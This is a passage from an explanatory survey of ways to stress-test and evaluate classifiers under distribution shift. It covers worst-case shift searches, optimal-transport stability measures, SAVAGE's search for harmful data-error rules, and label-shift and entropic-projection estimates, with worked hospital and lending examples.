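With λ = 2, the quadratic search found a more damaging shift than the reweighted search in 96% of the simulations and took 0.01 seconds instead of 2.14. At λ = 10, the reweighted search found more damaging shifts but exaggerated their effect enormously. Reweighting was fairly accurate when evaluating shifts found by the quadratic search, so the exaggeration came mainly from searching over noisy estimates, which tends to select shifts whose loss is overestimated. Thams and colleagues get the most reliable results by searching with the quadratic approximation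 and then evaluating the result with reweighting. Searching on one half of the records and evaluating on the other would guard against the same error.

The generator kept the appearance of a face with given attributes the same before and after each shift, as the method assumes, so the experiment tests the search and the estimates but not that assumption. A new scanner would violate that assumption, because the same patient would produce a different image. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) addresses this case by generating X-rays and mammograms as they might look with another scanner or another recorded sex. It reports that these images predicted performance under real shifts much better than conventional image distortions did. The evaluator still chooses which attribute to change, so this approach covers more kinds of shift but does not search for the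 most damaging one.

### The smallest change that causes a failure

Both of these methods need a limit on the shift before the search starts. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, instead ask the evaluator for an unacceptable level of loss and compute the smallest change to the data that would produce it. A larger required change means a more stable model. Banks do something similar in reverse stress testing, where analysts specify the failure first and then look for its most plausible causes (*Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, 2026).

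The size of a change comes from optimal transport, which measures the difference between two distributions by the cheapest way of moving one onto the other, as if they were heaps of earth. Ordinary optimal transport moves records. Blanchet and colleagues also attach a weight to each record, initially 1, so that a plan can alter the record's values, which is a corruption, or its weight, which is a subpopulation shift. One version of the cost per record is

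θ₁ · w · ‖x − x₀‖² + θ₂ · (w ln w − w + 1)

where x₀ are the original inputs, x the altered ones and w the new weight. The weights must still average 1, and changing a label has infinite cost. The evaluator chooses θ₁ and θ₂. An infinite θ₁ rules out corruption, and an infinite θ₂ rules out reweighting.

Suppose the evaluator of the first hospital's model wants to know how easily its error rate could reach 20%, and sets θ₁ and θ₂ to 1. The model already errs on 92 of the 1,000 patients. Suppose another 108 are near misses, on whom it would err if their standardised measurements moved by a squared distance of 0.5, and the rest are too far away to matter. Three plans reach the threshold:

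| Plan | Weight on the 92 errors | Near misses altered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting only | 2.17 | 0 | 0.054 |
| Corruption only | 1 | 108 | 0.054 |
| Cheapest combination | 1.56 | about 60 | 0.042 |

A test of either kind of shift alone would make this model look more stable than it is when both can happen together.

Finding the cheapest plan seems to require a search over every possible distribution, but Blanchet and colleagues prove that a much smaller problem has the same answer. For a target loss r, the minimum cost is

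max over h ≥ 0 of { h · r − θ₂ · ln( average of exp(vᵢ / θ₂) ) }

where vᵢ is the highest value of h times the loss, minus the cost of moving, that record i can reach. The number h acts as a reward for causing loss. If the loss simply counts errors, vᵢ is h − θ₁dᵢ or zero, whichever is larger, where dᵢ is the squared distance from record i to the nearest point that the model gets wrong. The computer then needs only those distances and a search over one number. In the example the solution is h = 0.5, at which altering a near miss costs exactly as much as it earns, so the plan alters some and leaves others.

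The distances are hard to find for a neural network. Blanchet and colleagues approximate the best alteration by gradient ascent, as Pias and colleagues did for deteriorating patients. If gradient ascent misses a smaller but equally damaging alteration, the model will look more stable than it is.

Keeping the label fixed suits measurement errors but not real changes in the inputs. If a patient's blood pressure really falls to a dangerous level, a model that correctly changes its prediction could be counted as failing.

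### Income, insurance and COVID-19

Blanchet and colleagues applied the measure to three prediction tasks. Two used Californian census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether a low-income person had public health insurance. The third used records of 6,882 Brazilian COVID-19 patients from early 2020 to predict who would die.

They trained a small neural network for each task in three ways: ordinary training; adversarial training, which fits the model to deliberately altered inputs; and tilted training, which gives more weight to records with high losses. On the income task, adversarial and tilted training both produced markedly more stable models than ordinary training. On all three tasks, adversarial training did better when the penalty on corruption was low, and tilted training did better when the penalty on reweighting was low.

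Given the design of the two training methods, anyone would expect these results, so they show that the measure behaves sensibly but not that it predicts failures in use. The income task also used an extreme threshold, an average cross-entropy loss of 3.0, whereas giving every person a 50% chance of a high income would score 0.69. The training method that best resists a collapse of that size may not best resist a rise in error from 18% to 25%.

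In a second set of tests, Blanchet and colleagues allowed only one input to change at a time and measured the smallest change that would raise the error rate to 40%. On the income and insurance tasks, both the neural network and a logistic regression were sensitive to the column recording whether a person was American Indian, among others. This led them to check accuracy by race. On the income task, the neural network's accuracy was 82% overall but only 72% for the racial group with the worst results. Adversarial training on the American Indian column alone improved the worst group's accuracy more than adversarial training on all the racial columns did.

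The improvement supports the diagnosis, but the measured sensitivity is harder to interpret because race is coded as yes-or-no columns, which the distance measure treats as ordinary numbers. The smallest alteration by that measure can therefore change a 0 to 0.4, a value no real person can have.

For COVID-19, both models were very sensitive to age. The logistic regression was highly accurate for patients under 40 and for those aged 70 or over, but its macro F1 score, which gives deaths and survivals equal importance, was much lower in both groups. It tended to predict survival for the young and death for the old, whatever their symptoms. Age strongly affects the risk of dying from COVID-19, so sensitivity to it is not a fault in itself. However, using separate models for each age group raised the F1 scores substantially, so the symptoms held information that the single model had underused.

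Monteiro and Loubes (2026) use optimal transport for a simpler purpose in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*. They choose a new average for one input, such as age, find the smallest change to the data that produces it, and plot the share of people for whom the model predicts a high income. When the target is an average, their solution adds the same amount to everyone's age and leaves every other column alone. A 17-year-old schoolchild becomes a 27-year-old with the same years of education, though Monteiro and Loubes describe the altered populations as realistic. They acknowledge that the altered people have no true labels, so the plot shows how predictions change but not whether they get worse.

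Combining corruption and reweighting in one measure describes a model's weaknesses more fully, but a team that sees its data shift still needs to know whether the cause is a data fault or a population change, because only a data fault can be repaired. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) therefore reproduces observed population changes and observed data faults as separate mechanisms on older records with known labels. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two generally improved estimates of both the model's current performance and the gain from repairing the data.

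## How can the most damaging pattern of data errors be found?

Errors in a lender's old records distort any model trained on them, while errors in a new application distort a finished model's prediction for that applicant. SAVAGE, a program by Zhu and colleagues, searches for the most damaging pattern of errors. In their main experiments, the researchers corrupt only the training data, which corresponds to the old records. They then rerun the whole pipeline (cleaning, training and any later adjustment of the predictions) and score the new model on clean test data. The score therefore measures how the pipeline handles errors in its training data. Edits to the test data, such as those in *Jenga*, stress a finished model instead.

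This design suits an organisation whose archives have gaps but whose live system accepts only complete forms. Salvador and colleagues also simulate this situation. The design requires clean records to start from. Developers who have only the faulty archive might never notice the damage, because their held-out records would contain the same faults as their training records.

### Writing an error as a rule

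SAVAGE describes errors with a dependency graph, in which each column appears twice, once with its true values and once as recorded. An arrow into a recorded column means that errors there depend on whatever the arrow comes from. For example, if people who pay their own medical bills leave their wages blank more often, an arrow runs from insurance status to recorded wage. The graph also contains random noise and can include an indicator of whether a record enters the dataset. It does not specify how the true values affect one another.

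A corruption template turns the arrows into a rule. The rule's condition sets a range for each column that influences the error, such as ages from 40 to 60. The template also specifies whether records that meet the condition lose a value, have their label flipped, or are dropped entirely. It leaves the ranges and the probability of an error for the search to set.

In one example, a lender's files lack the repayment outcomes of certain borrowers. With N as a random number between 0 and 1, the rule is

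recorded outcome = missing, if group = minority, true outcome = not repaid, and N ≤ 0.95

recorded outcome = true outcome, in all other cases

The gaps are MNAR, because they depend on the hidden outcome. (Zhu and colleagues call the hidden value "reject", which confuses the lender's decision with the borrower's repayment, but the rule works in the same way.)

Suppose the lender has 1,000 loans, and 60 of 200 minority borrowers and 160 of 800 other borrowers did not repay. The rule removes about 57 outcomes, less than 6%. A pipeline that drops records without an outcome then leaves 143 minority borrowers, including 3 who did not repay, a rate of 2% instead of 30%. The resulting model will badly underestimate the risk of lending to this group. If the lender lost 57 outcomes at random instead, the rate would stay near 30%.

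### Two nested searches

Before the search starts, the user sets limits on what counts as plausible. They can cap the expected share of damaged records, which Zhu and colleagues call the error budget, rule out impossible combinations of values, and keep the error probabilities within a believable interval. They can also supply the dependency graph themselves. The limits play the part of a robustness set, except that its members are ways of damaging the training data. Within them, SAVAGE looks for the error process M that minimises

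expected score of A(M(training data)) on the test data

where A is the pipeline and the score is a measure such as AUC. Any subset of the columns could trigger the errors, so there are far too many rules to try them all. SAVAGE therefore uses a beam search to choose the columns and a Bayesian search to choose the ranges and rates:

1. Start with conditions on a single column, such as occupation or age.
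2. For each condition, search for the ranges and error rate that lower the score most, retraining the model for every setting tried.
3. Keep only the few most damaging conditions, which form the beam.
4. Extend each of them by one more column, so that occupation becomes occupation and age, or occupation and race, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when no extension does more damage, or when the conditions reach a set number of columns.

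The Bayesian search in step 2 begins with a few random settings. It divides the settings tried so far into a more damaging group and a less damaging one, and estimates how densely each group covers the range of possible settings. It then tries the setting with the highest ratio of the first density to the second. If deleting 90% of values for people over 50 has done great harm and other settings have not, the next trials will mostly use similar settings. The search does not need gradients, so the pipeline can contain decision trees or cleaning steps that gradient-based attacks cannot handle.

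Zhu and colleagues narrow the search further by considering one type of error and one damaged column at a time, although they motivate the work with errors that interact. For missing values, they also require the condition to include the damaged column's true value and the label. In a test on employee records, these two requirements cut the possible graphs from 5,619 to 1,769 and kept all 16 that lowered AUC by 0.24 or more.

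Retraining takes up most of the search time. For the slower cleaning tools, SAVAGE finds the graph using a faster method, then tunes only the ranges and rates for the tool itself. With 30,000 mortgage records, this kept every search under 20 minutes, while a direct search took over three hours for one of the tools. The shortcut changed the final AUC by less than 0.01 for the two tools Zhu and colleagues checked.

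Beam search can miss the most damaging rule. If age and occupation do harm only in combination, the search may discard both before it tries them together. The search can therefore prove that a pipeline has a weakness, but not that it is safe. Zhu and colleagues overstate what SAVAGE can do when they write that it can assure users of robustness against realistic worst-case errors.

### How missing values can reverse a model

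Zhu and colleagues compared the beam search with a search that draws 100 dependency graphs at random. Both tuned the rules with the Bayesian search. The model was a logistic regression trained on Adult, a census dataset used to predict high incomes, with errors in at most half of the records. The table gives the AUC on clean test data for each way of handling missing values.

| Cleaning method | Random search | Beam search |
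|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Median imputation | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Iterative imputation (predicts each column from the others) | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| KNN imputation (averages the most similar records) | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| H2O | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| DiffPrep | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| BoostClean | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| AutoSklearn | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The last four are automated tools that choose or combine cleaning steps. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the columns to the very large number of possible graphs, few of which do much harm. They don't report whether the random graphs also had to include the label. If they didn't, part of the difference comes from that requirement rather than from the beam search.

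An AUC below 0.5 is worse than chance, which means that the model has learned some relationships backwards. Suppose that 240 of 400 graduates have high incomes, compared with 120 of 600 non-graduates. A model that uses only this column ranks graduates higher and has an AUC of 0.71. If the education entry is then deleted for 95% of the graduates with high incomes (228 of the 1,000 records), only 12 of the 172 remaining recorded graduates have high incomes (7%), compared with 20% of non-graduates. With graduates coded as 1 and non-graduates as 0, mean imputation fills the 228 gaps with 0.22. The average value is then 0.17 among people with high incomes and 0.25 among everyone else, so a logistic regression learns that graduates are less likely to have high incomes. On clean data, it ranks non-graduates higher and has an AUC of 0.29.

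Missing values placed at random did much less damage than those placed by SAVAGE. With BoostClean handling the missing values, Zhu and colleagues damaged up to half of the Adult training records at random, repeated this 100 times and kept the worst result, an AUC of 0.85. SAVAGE lowered the AUC to 0.58 by damaging at most 10% of the records. Two established data-poisoning attacks, which alter training data to damage a model, lowered it to 0.83 and 0.79. Such attacks usually rely on a model's gradients and ignore the cleaning step, so BoostClean may have put them at a disadvantage. The difference was larger for a small neural network with up to 30% of the records damaged, where the AUC was 0.34 under SAVAGE and 0.78 under the stronger of the two attacks.

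### Which pipelines suffer most

Most cleaning methods lost more than 0.05 in AUC when fewer than 10% of one column's entries were missing, and most lost more than 0.15 when 30% were missing. The losses were smaller on police stop-and-search records, which have fewer strongly predictive columns for the errors to damage.

Methods that learn from the other columns, such as KNN imputation, were generally more robust than mean imputation. DiffPrep, which adjusts its cleaning steps to suit the model, did best on credit-card data but was less consistent across settings. Median imputation was worse than mean imputation in every experiment, even though statisticians usually prefer the median when data contain errors. Yes-or-no columns are the cause. If 550 of 1,000 entries are "yes" and the rule deletes 150 of those "yes" entries, the mean of the remaining entries falls only from 0.55 to 0.47, but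 the median flips from "yes" to "no", so median imputation fills all 150 gaps with the wrong answer.

For the same budget, flipping labels or leaving out whole records did more harm than deleting values. On the employee data, a 25% budget for either error brought the AUC of every cleaning method below 0.45, about as low as with 50% missing values. Zhu and colleagues explain that these errors change the relationship between the label and the inputs more, which amounts to a strong concept shift in the training data.

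The effect of the cleaning method also depends on the model trained afterwards. On Adult with a 30% budget, the best and worst cleaning methods differed by 0.3 in AUC for a neural network, 0.2 for a decision tree and 0.1 for a random forest. A team that doesn't know which cleaning method suits its data would therefore risk least from a poor choice with the random forest. The neural network had only ten hidden neurons, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

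Methods designed to make models fairer also failed. Without errors, logistic regression had an F1 of 0.555 on Adult, and each of the four fairness methods reached at least 0.471. Zhu and colleagues then searched for the label errors that would most increase the gap between groups in the share of actual positives that the model found, changing at most 10% of the labels. Reweighing, which balances the groups by weighting records, ended with an F1 of 0.21 and a gap of 0.49, more than twice the gap with no fairness method (0.22). Fair Sampler, designed for data with wrong labels, kept the gap to 0.06, but its F1 was only 0.20. Another method had a gap of 0.01 only because it found almost no positives in any group, and its F1 was 0.01.

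Conformal prediction gives a range instead of a single number, and the true value should fall inside the range in a chosen share of cases. The method sets the width of the range by checking the model's errors on records not used to fit it. With a target of 95%, the standard version covered 96.2% of cases when Zhu and colleagues trained it on clean diabetes data, and 91.7% after SAVAGE had deleted values from about 23% of the training records. Coverage for a version built to handle missing values fell from 95% to 89%. That version's guarantee assumes that, given the other data, gaps do not depend on the label, but the gaps SAVAGE creates do.

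### Discovered rules against hand-written ones

A search is worth running only if it finds weaknesses that an expert would miss. Zhu and colleagues tested this against a benchmark called Shades-of-Null. Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Still More Shades of Null*, where they ran 29,736 pipelines to compare ways of filling in missing values. They wrote their deletion rules by hand. For a diabetes questionnaire from India, they chose four columns that predict the disease and that people might leave blank: family history, exercise, regular medicine and sound sleep. One of their MNAR rules deletes the family history answer for 25% of people with diabetes in the family and 5% of people without it. Other rules depend on sex or age, but none depends on whether the person has diabetes.

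SAVAGE found a rule that does. It deletes values for people with type 2 diabetes who have had at most two pregnancies and have no family history of the disease. Since Arif Khan and colleagues put gaps in both training and test data, Zhu and colleagues departed from their usual design and added MCAR gaps to the test data. The F1 scores were:

| Error budget | Hand-written rules | Discovered rule |
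|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.36 |

Tripling the budget hardly changed how much damage the hand-written rules did, so anyone relying on them would have concluded that the pipeline handles missing data well. Zhu and colleagues also tried all five of the benchmark's patterns, in case its published figure came from a mild one, and none lowered F1 below 0.86.

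The discovered rule is easy to interpret. If the damaged column is family history, the rule hides the answers of people who have diabetes but no relatives with it. Nearly everyone whose recorded answer is "no" is then healthy. The model learns to predict that people without a family history are healthy, so it misses those who have diabetes.

### Do real gaps depend on the label?

Comparing a rule that uses the label with rules that do not tests both the search and the decision to let errors depend on the label. An expert told to write a label-dependent rule by hand might have done as much damage. Zhu and colleagues reply that such errors are realistic and that testers need to include them. They point to loan files that lack repayment histories for the people most likely to default, and to medical records in which a "low-risk" flag leads doctors to order fewer tests.

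The reply is stronger for training data than for test data, because staff often complete a record after they know the outcome. A doctor who has diagnosed diabetes may ask about family history more carefully, or may stop asking. The Bordeaux trauma records are a real example, with oxygen readings missing more often for severely injured patients. But that is only a difference in rates, while the rules in SAVAGE can delete 95% of the values in one narrow group and none outside it. Zhu and colleagues give no evidence on how often real gaps are this one-sided, and they don't examine labels in their census-table analysis.

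But dependence on the label explains only part of the damage. In the test on employee records, 3,850 of the possible graphs left out the label, the damaged column's own value or both. Of these, 76 still lowered AUC by 0.16 to 0.24. A user who considers label-dependent errors implausible can exclude them and still find serious weaknesses.

### Searching and scoring on the same test set

SAVAGE retrains the model for each rule, scores it on the test set and keeps the rule with the lowest score. It also reports that score as the result, which can exaggerate the damage, as Thams and colleagues' reweighted search did. Using some of the clean records for the search and the rest for the final score would again guard against this.

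The size of the exaggeration depends on the number of test records. Adult has about 45,000 records, and chance could not explain a fall from 0.80 to 0.39. The diabetes data used for the prediction intervals cover only 442 patients. If a fifth of them are used for testing, coverage in a single run has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so choosing the most harmful of many trials could explain part of the 4.5-point drop. The difference between 0.88 and 0.81 on the Indian questionnaire, which covers about 900 people, is open to the same doubt, but the fall to 0.36 is not.

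One experiment by Zhu and colleagues bears on this problem, though they do not discuss it. They searched for rules in a 1% sample of 3.2 million mortgage records, then applied the rules they found to the full dataset. For every type of model, AUC on the full dataset was close to AUC on the sample, and some rules lowered AUC by more than 0.15. The weaknesses were therefore real and not just quirks of the sample. This check would be harder to repeat on the small medical datasets, because no larger dataset is available.

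### Who decides what is plausible?

Zhu and colleagues use "adversarial" to mean the most harmful error process within the limits that the user considers realistic, which need not be rare or extreme. SAVAGE returns a readable rule, so the user can exclude it if it seems absurd and run the search again. This is an advantage over poisoning attacks, which return a list of altered records that nobody can relate to a fault in data collection.

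A rule can be easy to read and still describe an unlikely pattern of errors. The experiments mostly limit the share of damaged records and let the search choose the group, and no lender or doctor assesses the rules it finds. Among the 5,619 graphs for the employee data, 87% lowered AUC by less than 0.08 even after tuning, so severe damage came from a small minority of patterns. Those patterns could still be the common ones in practice, and only someone who knows how the records were produced can judge whether they are. As with Thams and colleagues' shifts, that person should judge the rules before seeing the scores.

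### Searching the inputs of a finished model

The same search could stress-test a finished model with few changes. The evaluator would apply each rule to the test inputs without retraining the model, which would make the search much faster. Rules that depend on the label would be harder to justify, since nobody knows the outcome when a live system makes its prediction. The evaluator could replace the label with something staff can observe, such as how ill a patient looks, and let the search vary how strongly the missing values depend on it.

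In 2006, Globerson and Roweis proposed a method that trains a classifier to withstand the most harmful deletion of inputs at test time. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) compared it with training for the average effect of random deletions, using images of handwritten digits. Average-case training with a logistic loss made fewer errors at every level of deletion, and the paper concludes that considering the average case seems better. However, the test deleted each pixel with a fixed probability, which favours a method trained on random deletions. It doesn't show which method would do better against deletions chosen to do harm.

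More recent searches on tabular test data alter individual records. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) attacks nine models, including TabPFN, on a set of loan data. Records altered to attack the neural network RLN lowered its score from 68.1 to 0.0 out of 100. The same records lowered the score of TabPFN's second version from 59.6 to 19.9, although the attack had not used that model. Records altered to attack another network, STG, lowered TabPFN's score only to 52.1, so an evaluator who tested TabPFN on just those records would have thought it fairly robust.

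Such attacks can produce records that no applicant could have, for example by changing a monthly payment without changing the loan. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) presents AURORA, an open-source tool that addresses the lack of domain constraints in this kind of test and adjusts its robustness measure for the quality of the altered records. Even a realistic altered record shows only that the model fails on that applicant. With a rule like those SAVAGE finds, a data team also learns which column to check and for which people.

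## What can be inferred about a shift that is only partly observed?

The last two sections described searches for harm that a shift might do. Once a shift has happened, an evaluator can replace some of the guesswork with evidence from the target. The easiest evidence to get is a summary figure, such as the share of patients a hospital tests. Unlabelled records are harder to get. They contain each patient's inputs, which the evaluator can use to compute the model's predictions, but they don't show who is sick. Labelled records are the hardest to get, because someone has to make the diagnosis or wait for the outcome.

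### What a testing rate leaves open

Suppose that the second hospital has released only one figure, which is that it tests 22% of its patients. The evaluator assumes that 10% of them are sick, as at the first hospital, and that the model's four error rates still hold. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 are then sick and 220 have had the test, but the evaluator doesn't know how many are both. If s is the number of sick patients who had the test, the expected errors are:

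| Group | Patients | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | s | 10% | 0.1s |
| Sick, untested | 100 − s | 60% | 60 − 0.6s |
| Healthy, tested | 220 − s | 20% | 44 − 0.2s |
| Healthy, untested | 680 + s | 5% | 34 + 0.05s |
| All | 1,000 | | 138 − 0.65s |

Since s can be anything from 0 to 100, the overall error rate can range from 7.3% to 13.8%, and the error rate among the sick from 10% to 60%. The first hospital's 9.2% lies inside the overall range, so we can't tell from the testing rate whether the model does better or worse at the second hospital. If the share of sick patients could also be anywhere from 5% to 15%, the overall range would widen to 6.8% to 16.6%.

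Reporting a more informative figure would narrow the range, but measuring the testing rate on a million patients would not. For example, if the hospital reported that 18% of its tested patients are sick, s would be 40 and the error rate would be 11.2%, which is the true value.

### The limit for unlabelled records

Unlabelled records show which patients had the test and which of them trigger the model's alarm, but not which alarms are right. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that in general no number of such records can make up for the missing labels. They study models that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. For every class separately, the set should contain the true label in, say, 90% of cases, so that good results on healthy patients cannot hide failures on sick ones. Each class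 therefore needs its own cut-off, which depends on how the model scores the target patients who truly belong to that class.

The proof compares two possible targets that look identical without labels. Suppose that, according to the model's scores, "sick" fits a hospital's untested patients much less well than its tested ones. In the first version of the hospital, only tested patients are sick, while in the second, some untested patients are sick too. The inputs are the same, so any rule that works without labels returns the same sets in both versions. To cover the sick in the second version, the rule has to add "sick" to the sets of many untested patients, and all those additions are unnecessary in the first. Listing every label for every patient would always be safe, but it would give a doctor no information.

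The result holds when the shift is unrestricted. Han and colleagues stress that it doesn't rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or any other assumption that ties the target to the source. Their experiments show that coverage can depend heavily on the particular shift. They set a separate cut-off for each class on source data, aiming for 90% coverage, and compared this with one shared cut-off. When the source was clip art of household objects and the target was photographs, separate cut-offs raised coverage of the worst class from 19% to 86%. When the source and target were recordings of human actions from different sensors, overall coverage was 49% and coverage of the worst class was almost zero. An evaluator could not have predicted from the source cut-offs which of these outcomes to expect.

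### What each assumption buys

Under covariate shift, the evaluator can weight source records by their inputs. Weighting by test status alone puts the second hospital's estimated error rate at 8.8%, the same underestimate that shifting only the "tested" column gave earlier.

Under label shift, the evaluator first has to find the target's share of sick patients. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, describe two standard ways. One uses the confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each answer for each true label. At the first hospital, the model raises an alarm for 80% of the sick and 8% of the healthy. At the second, it raises an alarm for 13.2% of all patients. If π is the share of sick patients there, then

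0.132 = 0.80π + 0.08(1 − π)

which gives π = 7.2% and an estimated error rate of 8.9%. The other way uses predicted probabilities. It starts from the source's share of sick patients, averages the model's predictions on the target to get a new share, multiplies each patient's predicted probabilities by the ratio of new to old shares, rescales them to sum to 1, and repeats until the share settles. This requires the model's probabilities to be accurate at the source.

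Both estimates are wrong because the link between illness and testing changed at the second hospital, while the overall share of sick patients stayed the same. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk give a similar example. A disease affects 20% of younger and 40% of older people in the source, but 10% and 50% in the target. With equal numbers of young and old, the overall share is 30% in both, so a method that corrects only for a change in the overall share makes no adjustment. They assume that symptoms follow the same pattern in the source and the target for people of the same age and disease status, and estimate a separate disease rate for each age from the unlabelled target records. On hospital records, their method classified target patients better than label-shift methods did, particularly when the overall share had not changed.

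The same idea gives a formula for a fixed model's error rate. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) derives it for groups a, such as tested and untested patients:

target error = Σ q(a) · [ π(a) · miss rate(a) + (1 − π(a)) · false alarm rate(a) ]

Here q(a) is the group's share of the target and π(a) is the share of the group that is sick. The miss and false alarm rates come from labelled source records, and π(a) comes from the alarm rate in each group. At the second hospital, the model raises an alarm for 32.7% of tested patients and 7.7% of untested ones. Solving the earlier equation within each group gives 40 sick patients among the tested and 60 among the untested, which gives the correct error rate of 11.2%.

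| Assumption | Estimated error | Estimated share sick |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, weighting by test status | 8.8% | 8.9% |
| Label shift | 8.9% | 7.2% |
| Label shift within tested and within untested | 11.2% | 10.0% |
| True values | 11.2% | 10.0% |

### Would the data show a wrong assumption?

The unlabelled records alone cannot show that the covariate shift assumption fails here, because they contain no information about how illness relates to testing. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states more generally that the type of shift is difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

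Label shift has more consequences that an evaluator can check. If it held, every input would imply the same share of sick patients. The alarm rate implies 7.2%, but the testing rate implies 3.3%, given that the first hospital tests 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Chance could explain this difference with 1,000 patients but not with 10,000, provided that the evaluator knows the first hospital's rates accurately.

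The second hospital fits the assumption of label shift within groups only because the example was constructed that way. Suppose that the untested sick patients there have milder symptoms, and the model misses 80% of them instead of 60%. The alarm rate among the untested then falls to 6.2%, and the formula underestimates how many of them are sick. The estimated error rate is 9.3%, while the true rate is 12.4%. This mistake can't be detected from the alarm rates alone, but the formula also puts the share of patients who are sick at only 6.6%. If the hospital separately reports 10%, the evaluator knows that something is wrong. It is therefore useful to keep one figure out of the estimate as a check.

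Gaps in the source data can also bias a weighted estimate (*Rethinking external validation for the target population*, 2026), but they are easier to detect because finding them requires only the inputs.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A classifier usually attaches a probability to its answer. If those probabilities are accurate, their average over the target records estimates the share of correct answers. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, compare this method with a variant that uses labelled source data to set a threshold, so that the share of source records above it equals the model's accuracy on that data. The variant then estimates accuracy on the target data as the share of target records above the same threshold.

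Suppose the hospital model's confidence matches its accuracy at the first hospital for each combination of test status and alarm. Averaging that confidence over the second hospital's patients gives an estimated error rate of 9.3%. This is slightly better than the covariate-shift estimate from test status alone, but it relies on the same assumption. An alarm for a tested patient was right two-thirds of the time at the first hospital but is right only half the time at the second, and the model's confidence doesn't drop to reflect this.

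Liu and colleagues point out that both methods also go wrong when a class is scarce in the training data and common in the target data. Their method, ALSA, uses the raw outputs from which a network calculates its probabilities, and learns from labelled source data which regions of those outputs tend to contain correct answers. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, for one of the two versions of ALSA.

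| Target data | Average confidence | Threshold | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 4.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Amazon reviews, first subpopulation shift | 3.7 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Corrupted photographs (CIFAR-100C) | 9.5 | 3.9 | 6.6 |

The threshold method is much better than average confidence on the photographs and worse on the reviews. An evaluator without target labels cannot tell which case applies.

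Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that the underlying problem is relying only on the model's own outputs, since a model can be consistently wrong and still confident. They also use predictions from CLIP, the image-and-caption model described earlier. Their method rescales CLIP's probabilities to resemble the model's, blends the two sets of predictions by confidence, and measures how well the model's answers agree with the blend. Its accuracy estimates were off by 6.53 percentage points on average, compared with 6.72 for the next-best method. Replacing CLIP with another outside model, SigLIP, raised the average error to 7.32 points, a larger difference than the gap between the two methods. If the model and the outside model make the same mistakes, they agree and the estimate is too high, which can't be detected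 from the unlabelled images.

### Entropic Projection Alignment

Another approach looks for the distribution closest to the source that has the target's known statistics. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for weights that average 1 is the average of w ln w. It is zero when all the weights are equal and grows as they become more uneven. The method, EPA for short, has four steps:

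1. Choose the statistics Φ to match. Amoukou and colleagues divide each input, and the model's prediction, into 10 bins and use the share of records in each bin.
2. Calculate the average μ of those statistics over the unlabelled target records. If no weighting of the source can reach μ, replace it with the nearest value that one can reach.
3. Give each source record a weight proportional to exp(ξ · Φ(xᵢ)), where ξ minimises ln( average of exp(ξ · Φ(xᵢ)) ) − ξ · μ.
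4. Average the model's losses on the labelled source records, using these weights.

The function in step 3 is convex, so a computer can find its single minimum quickly. The search has one parameter per statistic, regardless of the number of records. The weights stay as even as the constraints allow, so the estimate depends less on a few records than an estimate based on an estimated density ratio does.

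Matching only the second hospital's testing rate gives ξ = −0.22, with a weight of 0.85 for tested patients and 1.05 for untested ones. The estimated error rate is 8.8%, the same as with covariate-shift weighting. The share of sick patients falls to 8.9% because most sick patients at the first hospital are tested, and tested patients now have less weight.

Adding the second hospital's 10% share of sick patients as a second constraint hardly helps. The estimate becomes 8.9%, and it implies that 75 of the 100 sick patients were tested, when the true number is 40. At the first hospital, the odds of being tested are 16 times as high for the sick as for the healthy, compared with only 2.7 times at the second. The closest distribution keeps the first hospital's ratio unless a constraint changes it. Matching the testing rate and the alarm rate, which is closer to the authors' recommended choice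 of statistics, gives 8.5%. In each case the method picks one point in or near the range of 7.3% to 13.8% by assuming that the shift was probably as small as the figures allow.

Amoukou and colleagues justify the method with a bound. For a loss such as the error rate, the estimate differs from the true target loss by at most

disc + λ

The term disc measures how much the disagreement between any two models of the kind in use can differ between the weighted source and the target. Matching the right statistics brings it to zero, but matching averages alone may not. A hospital with patients split evenly between ages 40 and 60 has the same average age as one split evenly between 20 and 80, but a model that changes its answer at 70 gives one answer for everyone in the first hospital and two different answers in the second. The term λ is the lowest combined loss that any single model could achieve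 on the weighted source and the target. The method's main assumption is that λ is small, meaning that one model could do well on both. In the hospital example, the model's error rates show only that λ is at most 19.7 percentage points (8.5 + 11.2). The estimate could therefore be 2.7 points too low and still be well within the bound.

EPA was tested on three datasets of incomes, credit records and health surveys. Each dataset was split by one column at a time, for example at the median age. One part, plus a tenth of the other, became the source, and the rest became the target. This produced 292 covariate shifts. In further tests, the share of positive labels also changed, from 20% in the source to 50% in the target. The loss was the distance between the predicted probability and the true label. EPA's estimates were off by 0.007 to 0.014 on average under the covariate shifts and by 0.031 to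 0.064 when the labels shifted too. The strongest competing method, SEES-C, was slightly better in one band of each kind of shift and usually worse elsewhere, with errors of up to 0.222 in the label-shift tests. EPA took 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 448 for SEES-C.

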